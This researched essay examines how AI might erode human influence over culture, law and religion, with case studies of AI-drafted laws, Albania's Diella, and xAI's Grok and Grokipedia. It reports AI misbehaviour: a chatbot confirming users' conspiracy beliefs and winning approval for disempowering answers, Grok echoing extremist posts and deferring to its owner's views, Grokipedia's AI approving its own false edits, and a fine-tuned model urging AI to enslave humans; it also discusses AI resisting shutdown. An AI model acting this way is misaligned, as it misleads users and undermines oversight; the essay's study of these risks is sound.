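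As more people use AI, it becomes harder to do without. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the law, where people need a lawyer to deal with a system too complicated for them. A musician might similarly need AI to get other AI systems to recommend her songs.

Societies can learn to resist harmful content, but this takes time. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "cultural antibodies" for the habits of suspicion that people develop. Over decades, people have learned to distrust spam and to worry about addictive games and social media feeds. They have had little practice with realistic fake videos or an AI partner that seems to love them.

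AI could also produce new threats faster than people learn to recognise them. A newspaper can test two headlines and keep the one that gets more clicks, but an AI system could test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory and keep improving the ones that spread most. People sometimes adapt quickly, as when scientists stopped using "delve", a word associated with AI writing, but a single word is easy to spot.

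### Marginal or powerless

One of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe for culture is *relative disempowerment*, in which human culture thrives but matters less. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools and media to make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, but have little influence over the states they live in. People might make more music and films than ever, while AI systems produce most of what anyone sees and decide who sees it. Kulveit and colleagues don't consider this obviously bad in itself, but they think people would be much less able to correct a harmful trend.

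In *absolute disempowerment*, people no longer benefit. Culture might change too fast for them to follow, with AI systems making most of it for one another. Or rival AI networks might use people as a resource in ideological struggles that those people could not understand. Of the versions defined earlier, relative disempowerment roughly matches the middle one, unless it becomes permanent, and absolute disempowerment is an extreme form of the strong one.

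### How one loss could cause others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture, politics and markets can damage one another as well as correct one another, so voters or markets might not fix a culture that went wrong. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes to smoking. A company that sold AI companions could likewise advertise to make them respectable and lobby against limits on them, then spend the extra profits on more of both.

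Measures that protect human influence in one area can weaken it in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes the companies that own the AI to pay everyone an income. People can still buy things, but the government now supports them instead of depending on their taxes, so it has less reason to listen to them. If the government protects citizens from manipulative AI content by deciding what may circulate, it gains power over what they think. If voters get more direct control over the government, whoever or whatever influences voters gains power too.

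These examples show that the loops can exist but don't show how strong they are. Governments have curbed tobacco advertising despite the industry's money, and smoking has fallen substantially in many countries. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how often such corrections succeed. They think people can still intervene, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

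### Human audiences still choose

One objection is that people decide what lasts, however much AI produces. The music figures support this, since AI tracks make up about half of new uploads but listeners mostly ignore them. *Technohybridism* (2026), a study of how AI affects language, treats machine-made wording as a new source of variation from which people and institutions still select.

People do not automatically keep a machine's ideas, even good ones. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, participants in a 2022 experiment copied an AI's unintuitive but superior solution to a problem, but the people who learned from them did not keep using it. In a later experiment, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, 2025) found that human groups can preserve machine discoveries under certain conditions.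 For example, people must be able to learn the discovery, teach it to others, and see that it works. AlphaGo's strategies met these conditions because professionals could study them and the games had winners. It would be harder to see whether a new idea about raising children works.

The reply is that people choose only from what they see. A listener may feel free while picking from ten songs that a program chose out of a hundred million. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems may increasingly become the audience too. If people have AI agents summarize the news for them, journalists will write for the agents, as some already do for search engines. In the toy example, w would then fall even though no one had given up the right to choose.

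It is hard to say how far human influence over culture has already fallen, and it probably varies. People have less say when a chatbot reads twenty sources and gives one answer than they do on music services.

### Demanding preconditions

For the whole scenario to happen, AI must become cheaper or better than people at nearly everything that matters to a society. Those who hold back from using it must lose out to competitors who don't. Governments must fail to stop the process or decide not to, and the people losing influence must fail to organise.

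In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes the last of these conditions. He objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", with plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process. He considers this a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In his view, people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does, much as rumours can cause a run on a healthy bank. He expects fear of AI to produce political movements, countermovements and different policies in different countries, and perhaps serious conflict well before AI can replace everybody.

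Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition gradually weakens opposition. A publisher that insists on human editors has higher costs than one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind a rival that uses it freely. They expect most limits on AI to be temporary, because the more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it.

Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* is a poor forecast of events. Tidal's ban on AI music is the kind of slowing feedback he has in mind, but it is an easy case because the ban removed tracks that hardly anyone played. A better test of his view would be a company or country that gave up something profitable for years while its rivals did not.

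### Advice from a well-behaved AI

If AI systems really served people, they might warn their users that humans were losing influence over culture. But Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this loss, because it can happen even when every AI does its job properly.

Suppose an editor asks an honest AI adviser whether to replace half her reporters with AI. Her competitors have already done so, and her paper is losing money. The adviser may tell her that a country without reporters will be worse off, but that keeping hers will probably bankrupt the paper. Even if every editor in the country gets the same good advice, they will all still cut their staff.

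The warning would be more useful if the editors could agree to act together, and AI might help them do so. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. An AI that helped a hundred newspapers negotiate a common rule would do more than one that only warned them. The objection therefore has some merit, but it assumes that people will use AI to coordinate and that developers will build systems that put users' long-term interests first. Current training does not reliably produce such systems, according to a study of real conversations with Claude.

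### Would people notice?

That study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is the largest so far on disempowerment in actual chatbot use. Two of its authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that a chatbot might give users false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or make decisions for them that ought to reflect their own values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

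Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Claude sometimes agreed with users that they were the target of a conspiracy. It also wrote romantic messages for people who apparently sent them word for word and returned to ask what to say next. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

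The ratings are rough. More than 95 per cent fell within one level of a human's rating, but a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The study also measured individuals rather than societies. People who let a chatbot write their love letters may be losing something, but they still have the right to vote.

The study's most relevant finding is that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Some users expressed regret after sending messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". People can notice this kind of disempowerment, but they often seem to like it at the time, so a company that trains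 its models on user approval may increase it.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) makes a more radical argument, that losing influence over culture keeps people from noticing the loss. People know when they lose their jobs or their votes, but they judge culture by preferences they got from it, so if AI changes those preferences, they will feel only that they want different things. This could explain why people might not resist, but it could also make the theory impossible to test, because both contentment and protest would be compatible with it. Preferences also changed before AI, as every generation acquired tastes that its grandparents disliked.

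But people can detect a loss of influence without feeling it. Human dominance, as defined earlier, depends on who originates and selects shared ideas, and researchers can measure some of that. For instance, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking what share of the most widely consumed content is made by humans and how many close relationships people have with AI. A society could find that human influence had halved even if most of its members were happy, and could then debate whether to respond.

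### Could people take it back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose their influence and that they have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Much of the evidence people cite for permanent disempowerment concerns only the loss of influence.

In the toy example, if people go back to doing 90 per cent of the selecting after ten rounds at w = 0.4, A recovers its losses within three rounds. With these numbers, cultural drift is reversible unless everyone has forgotten A or nobody can raise w again.

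*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests how people might lose the ability to challenge AI decisions. Institutions find human deliberation slow and hand more decisions to AI, so people get less and less practice at making them. This is plausible for skills that people keep only through practice, such as running a central bank in a crisis. But the paper proposes this chain of causes without measurements, and people have recovered lost abilities before. For example, they revived Hebrew as an everyday spoken language after well over a thousand years, with the help of texts that earlier generations had kept.

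Control over force and money would be harder for people to recover than skills. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even dictators have needed soldiers who might refuse to fire and workers who might go on strike. In 2026 a parliament that wanted to limit recommender systems could still pass a law, send human inspectors and pay them from taxes on human wages. If AI did the inspections and policing and earned most of the country's income, the public might still want the law but be unable to press for it through strikes or boycotts.

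## When AI-written text becomes law, policy or doctrine

Laws, regulations, court orders and religious rulings need somebody with the authority to adopt them, as the dog-lead bill did, whereas a song or an opinion can spread without anybody's approval. For each AI-written text that needs adoption, the questions are therefore who drafted it, who read it, who approved it, and who could still overturn it.

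### A water-meter law in Porto Alegre

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for a municipal law to stop the water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. His request, quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*, was about 250 characters long, and ChatGPT produced a text in 15 seconds. Rosário put it to his 35 colleagues unchanged, according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner (2023), and did not tell them where it came from. Several committees examined it and the council passed it unanimously that October, according to Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT*. Rosário revealed its origin six days after it took effect.

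ChatGPT wrote the text of the law, but Rosário had already decided what the law should do. He told reporters that ChatGPT had also suggested a 30-day deadline for replacing a stolen meter, which he had not thought of. That contribution was small, and the councillors had the text when they voted.

The councillors did not know that AI had written the proposal. If he had told them, Rosário said in remarks carried by Fox News, it "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". He had also chosen a subject that nobody would object to. A Wall Street Journal profile of him, reprinted by To Vima, calls the law "purposefully boring". The councillors could still judge a short, simple rule on its merits, and a later majority could repeal it. We can infer little from this case about how a council would treat a long or divisive bill written by AI.

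### Rules in twenty minutes

Governments have since announced much larger plans. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office, and the Financial Times reported that the country wanted AI to help write new laws and amend old ones. The system would also track the effects of existing laws and propose changes, so it would help set the agenda as well as draft text. Officials expected lawmaking to become 70 per cent faster. Under the plan, the country's rulers and cabinet would still decide whether to adopt laws.

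ProPublica reported in January 2026, from agency records and interviews with six employees, that the US Department of Transportation intended to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals. "We want good enough," its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting, according to the meeting notes. He said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft, and that a rule could go from idea to complete draft in 30 days. The process often takes months or years.

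At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. He typed in a topic an audience member had suggested, and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. Another concluded that the staff's future job would be "to proofread this machine product".

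One employee recalled that the presenter was not worried about the preambles to such documents because he considered most of their contents "word salad". But agencies use the preamble to explain why they chose a rule, and American courts can strike a rule down if the explanation is inadequate. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down the same department's decision to drop a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags because the department had not given good enough reasons. If Gemini writes the explanation after officials have chosen the rule, it may give reasons that nobody actually had.

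A draft federal rule is supposed to get plenty of human scrutiny. A White House office reviews it, the public comments on it, and opponents can challenge the final rule in court. But the department has fewer people to do the checking, because it has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since the president returned to office. Federal agencies also already use AI to sort public comments. A lobbyist could use one model to write comments on a rule that Gemini had drafted, and another model could summarise those comments for the official who signs the rule. One manager at the department predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

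The department had done much less in practice. One employee told ProPublica that it had used AI to draft a single aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear", but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government claimed to have given authority to a machine. Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's online services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister, and The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders* reported that it would make all decisions on public contracts. In a recorded video, a female avatar in traditional dress told parliament that it had no personal ambitions or interests.

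Presidential decrees, however, made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded within weeks that Diella was "not really part of the government". Diella has no building, staff or budget of its own, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it.

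A year after the announcement, Diella's part in public tenders remained unclear. ABC Color reports that the head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. Even if a program can't take bribes, the people who maintain it might. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors had accused senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for bribes, though Diella's development was not among the contracts in question.

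Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike the passages about Diella from the decrees. The court refused on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026), it found that the decrees had not appointed Diella to the cabinet. The court held that Diella is a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The official who holds the power remains responsible for anything done through the system. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges also wanted institutions to be able to suspend such a system if its data might have been manipulated.

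The court dismissed the case without ruling on the merits, so it did not settle whether a government could ever appoint an AI minister. Two judges dissented, saying a government could not, because a minister must be a natural person who answers politically and legally for decisions. In their view, presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image. Another judge agreed with the dismissal but complained that the majority had discussed questions nobody had asked it to decide. Later courts may therefore disagree about how much weight to give the majority's general remarks on AI.

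Rama has since retreated from the original promise. In November 2026 he presented a new procurement system in which people will still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. The government was only then ready to start building it. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni. *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning".

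Diella never had the authority that headlines claimed, but the new plan could give it considerable influence. It is meant to supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. Officials will have the legal right to reject the result of these steps, but very little independent information on which to base that decision.

### When approval is a formality

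Two American federal judges have issued AI-assisted rulings without checking them properly. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling that contained invented quotations. In letters that the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman published in October 2025, both judges said that junior staff had used AI and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, and Wingate replaced his order within days, but it was legally binding until then.

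Those drafts escaped review by mistake. A harder problem arises when a person reviews a machine's work but accepts it too readily, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

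| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans when the suggestion was wrong. All of them were qualified to disagree and had the scan in front of them.

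Studies of officials give a more mixed picture. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because people may defer too much to experts as well, and because the civil servants took part soon after a national scandal in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

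Officials rarely overrode a computer's output in Poland but often did in Kentucky. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. They had little time, and some feared that their superiors would question a change. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider a computed risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that following the recommendations would have meant releasing about 90 per cent of defendants without money bail, but judges released only 29 per cent that way. Judges faced a different risk from the clerks, which may explain the contrast: they could attract bad publicity by freeing a defendant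 who turned out to be dangerous.

These cases suggest some ways to tell real approval from a formality. One is the rejection rate, provided that somebody also audits the drafts. If a share f of drafts has serious faults and officials reject or correct a share r, then at least

1 − r/f

of the faulty drafts get through whenever r is smaller than f. Suppose an audit finds serious faults in 10 per cent of drafts and officials send back 1 per cent. At least nine in ten of the faulty drafts have then passed. Without the audit, a low rejection rate could just mean that the drafts are good.

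Another sign is how much time reviewers had. A 900-page bill takes 15 hours to read, at 250 words a page and 250 words a minute. If members receive it the evening before the vote, none of them can have read it all, though they may have divided it up. An institution can also test its reviewers by planting errors, as airport security does when its software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of harmless bags. A ministry could plant a few bad clauses in drafts, count how many its lawyers find, and remove the rest before releasing the drafts.

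Long before AI existed, ministers signed papers they had not read. They relied on civil servants who had read them, or at least on the person who wrote them. If a model writes the draft and nobody below the minister reads it closely, a rule can take effect without any person having chosen its wording.

| Text | Drafter | Human check | Source of authority | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
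| Porto Alegre ordinance | ChatGPT, on a councillor's request | Committees, unaware of the drafter | Council vote | Council, courts |
| US transport rules (planned) | Gemini, with staff | Staff, White House office, public comment | Department's legal powers | Department, courts, Congress |
| Mississippi court order | A law clerk using AI | Skipped by mistake | The judge's office | The judge, higher courts |
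| Albanian tenders (planned) | Officials, under Diella's supervision | Officials, details unsettled | Officials' legal powers | Officials, courts |

No machine gained legal authority in any of these cases. AI took over the drafting in the first and third, and perhaps part of the judgement too, since Rosário accepted a provision he hadn't thought of and the Mississippi order was issued unchecked. This is enough to support the weak version of Harari's claim. The middle version would require such use of AI to become routine for more important laws than a water-meter ordinance.

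### Who may interpret a holy book?

Harari expects religions based on books to be especially vulnerable. At Davos, according to Digital Watch, he asked what happens to such a religion "when the greatest expert on the holy book is an AI". Judaism has already had a partial test. Since the 1960s, Israeli scholars have been building the Responsa Project, now at Bar-Ilan University, a searchable collection of the Bible, the Talmud and many centuries of rabbinic rulings. It holds more text than any rabbi can remember. It has changed how rabbis do research, but they still make the rulings. A search program only finds passages, while a chatbot also answers the question, so a person who gets a fluent answer from one may never ask a rabbi.

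The Catholic Church leaves the least room for a machine. *Dei Verbum*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 text on revelation, entrusts authoritative interpretation exclusively to the Church's living teaching office, meaning the pope and bishops. A system that knew scripture better than every bishop would therefore still have no right to settle its meaning. In January 2025 the Vatican's note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, warned against putting something humans had made in the place of God. Later that year, Pope Leo XIV said he had refused to authorise an AI version of himself that would give people audiences.

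In April 2024 the American group Catholic Answers launched "Father Justin", a chatbot presented as an animated priest that answered questions about the faith. The character claimed to be a real priest and went through the words of absolution with a user. In Catholic teaching only an ordained priest can absolve, so the words had no effect. Within days the group removed the character's priestly title and clothing and renamed it Justin.

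In Sunni Islam, authority is more dispersed. A fatwa is an answer from a qualified scholar, or mufti, to a question of religious law, and it usually binds only people who choose to follow that scholar. Egypt's official fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, held a conference on muftis and AI in August 2025. The body's head, Nazir Ayyad, accepts AI as an aid to a mufti but not as a replacement. Still, a believer who trusts a chatbot's answers can follow them without anyone's permission.

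Many Protestants hold that believers can read scripture for themselves, so no central office can stop them from using AI to interpret it. *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019), issued by a group of American evangelical leaders, denies that technology should have moral agency or the authority that God gave to humans. But a churchgoer who asks a chatbot every morning what a verse means may take her theology from it without regarding it as an authority. Harari's forecast is more plausible for these Protestants than for the Catholic Church, and it would be hard to detect if it came true, because no one would have to change a doctrine.

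Congregations may also care who is speaking. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues randomly assigned visitors at a Taoist temple to hear a sermon from a human or a robot. Those who heard the robot found the preacher less credible and reported weaker religious commitment afterwards than those who heard the human. But they knew they were listening to a robot, so a sermon that a human preacher had copied from a chatbot might not have had the same effect.

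A new religion would not have to overcome an existing hierarchy. Harari pointed out at Davos that almost all religions have claimed to come from a non-human intelligence. But people learned of those revelations from prophets and apostles whom they knew or had heard about, and who often suffered for their message. An AI religion would have to find human witnesses like these or win trust without them.

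Harari himself acknowledges another limit on AI's religious authority. He said that every religion contains a tension between the letter and the spirit, and that there was no evidence that AI feels anything. If believers value compassion or a holy life above learning, knowing their scripture best will not automatically make an AI their guide.

### An author that cannot own its work

Under American copyright law, a machine cannot be an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with his AI system as its sole creator. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later, leaving the ruling in place. The appeals court relied on the wording of the statute, which assumes that an author has a lifespan and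 can have a family. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and can pass to a surviving spouse or children. Under the ruling, people can still claim copyright in work they make with AI's help if they contribute enough themselves.

This barrier matters less to Harari's argument than it may seem. Copyright lets its owner stop others from copying a text, but a text can bind people without it. American statutes and court opinions have no copyright, and everybody has to obey them. The lack of copyright might even help AI-written texts spread, because anyone may reprint a machine's scripture or model law for free.

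### Should the law treat AI as a person?

Legal personhood would be a more serious change, because it would let an AI system own property and sue. Harari's warning at Davos was mainly about competition between countries. In his example, one country refuses to recognise AI systems as persons, but the United States recognises millions of them and they start companies. If those companies invented financial products that no human could understand, the first country would have to either admit the companies or cut itself off from American finance. He told the leaders in his audience that in ten years it would be too late to choose. He also said they should have acted a decade earlier on social media, where bots have long passed as people.

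Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and natural features such as rivers. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. By 2020 the Parliament opposed giving AI systems legal personality. These decisions weaken the suggestion that governments are moving towards recognising AI as a legal person, though a later legislature could reverse any of them.

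A ban on legal personhood for AI may not stop a program from controlling a company. In a 2015 article, the law professor Shawn Bayern described how somebody could set up an American limited liability company, write an operating agreement that tells it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its only remaining member. The program would then control a legal person without being one itself. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this, and under many state laws a company is dissolved if it has no members for a set period. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, also requires every director of a corporation to be human.

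Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a different objection to personhood in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They feared that people would use AI persons to avoid liability. If a trading program ruined its customers, they could sue only the program, which might own nothing. On this view, the main danger is human irresponsibility, so Harari's machine companies would be worrying even if a person secretly gave every order.

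Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue the opposite in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They reason that an AI system that cannot own property or make contracts has little to lose by fighting people who may switch it off or alter its goals. If it could trade with them and enforce contracts in court, it would have more to gain from peace. The argument assumes that the system has its own goals and the power to resist, but current evidence that AI systems have their own goals is weak. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would also give AI systems the economic power that Harari wants to deny them.

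Even full legal personhood would not let an AI system make law. Companies are legal persons, but they cannot vote in a parliament or sign a bill.

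## Do machines gain the influence, or their owners?

When AI-written text became law or a court order, people gave it its authority. People also own the models, write their standing instructions and pay for the computers. Citing these facts, critics of Harari often accept that AI content may spread, persuade and shape laws, but argue that the influence goes to the companies, states and campaigners who build, tune and deploy the systems. On this view, influence remains with humans but is concentrated among fewer of them.

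If the objection is right, human dominance continues and the middle and strong versions of the claim are false, but that is little comfort to people who don't own the machines. A newspaper owner who wants slanted coverage has to find editors willing to produce it, and they can resign or talk to a rival paper. A chatbot's owner can change what millions of people read by editing a paragraph of instructions. Governments can also demand changes. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

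### Changing Grok's answers

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. It answers users on X, the social network Musk also controls. Grok is a good test of an owner's control because Musk often says in public how he wants it to answer.

In February 2025 users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, and started publishing Grok's instructions. Outsiders can't check either explanation, but if both are true, employees could alter Grok's politics without the owner's consent.

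Musk's corrections to Grok had mixed results. In June, Grok responded that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail" and promised to work on it. In early July, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Two days later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction. It later blamed old code, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to.

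For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), the New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Single answers were easier to change. On 10 July Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for an "idiotic response", and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead.

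The two main ways for an owner to change a model's answers are new instructions and further training. New instructions take effect at once and cost almost nothing, but one sentence can affect answers on subjects its author never considered. Further training changes the model more deeply and can also be cheap. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado gave an OpenAI model right-wing opinions for less than $300 in computing costs. But training can also have unwanted effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, and it began recommending, in answers to questions unrelated to code, that AI should enslave humans.

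An owner can also have influence without giving an order. In July 2025 Simon Willison asked the newly released Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and watched it search X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. He found no instruction telling it to do this. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, had looked for what the company or Musk might have said. xAI changed the model's instructions to discourage this.

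### An encyclopedia that approved its own edits

Musk's larger project is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 to compete with Wikipedia, which he considers too left-wing. According to Fortune (2025), he said Grok takes a source such as a Wikipedia page, determines what is true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrites the page. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) quotes him as saying that programmers told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete."

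Wikipedia's licence allows this, and much of the result still closely matched Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56 per cent of the Grokipedia articles it collected carried Wikipedia's licence. These were on average 90 per cent similar to the originals, and the rest were 77 per cent similar. Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them were reliable. It cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times, a tiny fraction of its references, whereas English Wikipedia did not cite it.

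Readers can suggest changes through a form, and Grok decides whether to accept them. Grok also suggests changes itself, and *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), a report in the Columbia Journalism Review, found that these had come to make up more than three-quarters of all suggestions. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 per cent of those from people. It once proposed adding a dispute with a television host to the article on the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, then rejected the idea because it would "dilute focus on notable events". It also suggested adding to Musk's article a claim that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. The files had mentioned him several times, though a mention does not imply wrongdoing.

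No person chose or approved these edits, so they count as autonomous content. Yet Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms, told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project." In *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, McGrady (2025) describes it as a step back from Wikipedia to an older model of control from above. Grokipedia is both one person's project and a source of autonomous content. Musk chose its purpose, model and starting material, but nobody could check all of its articles, which now number more than six million. Spending one minute on each would take a person over eleven years without sleep.

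The errors suggest that no one checks the articles. Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found an article that merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name. He counted 32 mistakes in another article, which was about him alone and was labeled as fact-checked by Grok.

#### How many people read it?

Grokipedia has almost as many articles as English Wikipedia, which has about seven million, but its audience is far smaller. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.7 million visits in June 2026. *Wikipedia at 25* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that Wikipedia, across all languages, averaged about 508 million page views a day over the past decade. Even at ten pages per visit, Grokipedia's traffic would be less than 0.5 per cent of Wikipedia's.

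The site's own page counters record 83 million views since launch for the article on Barack Obama alone, which is hard to reconcile with 6.7 million visits a month to the whole site. Programs that copy webpages may account for much of the difference.

Grokipedia can also reach people who have never visited it, through other companies' chatbots. DiResta and Robertson report a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers from ChatGPT and other AI systems, compared with roughly 25 million of Wikipedia. That is about 1.4 per cent as many, which is higher than its share of readers.

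### Further right, and sometimes further left

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared the two sites' articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found that Grokipedia kept largely the same stories about who did what to whom. The main differences were in evaluative language, which was more moralising in Grokipedia and put more stress on conflict.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) analyzes biographies of politicians with a program that estimates, from a sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives or liberals. Wikipedia reports neutrally that the Republican governor Mike DeWine signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia opens its version of the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The program's estimate of the probability that the author supports conservatives was close to zero for Wikipedia's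 sentence and close to one for Grokipedia's.

In February 2026, 89 per cent of Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while Democratic ones barely moved on average. Koch and Posztos then compared the shifts with politicians' voting records in Congress, scored from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The relationship in November was roughly

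shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, near where many Democrats score. Politicians more liberal than that move left, so their biographies read as if a more liberal author had written them. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. But by their formula, a politician at −0.6 moves left by only about 0.07, while one at 0.6 moves right by about 0.20. They acknowledge that their program cannot tell an author who takes a side from one who describes someone's positions at length.

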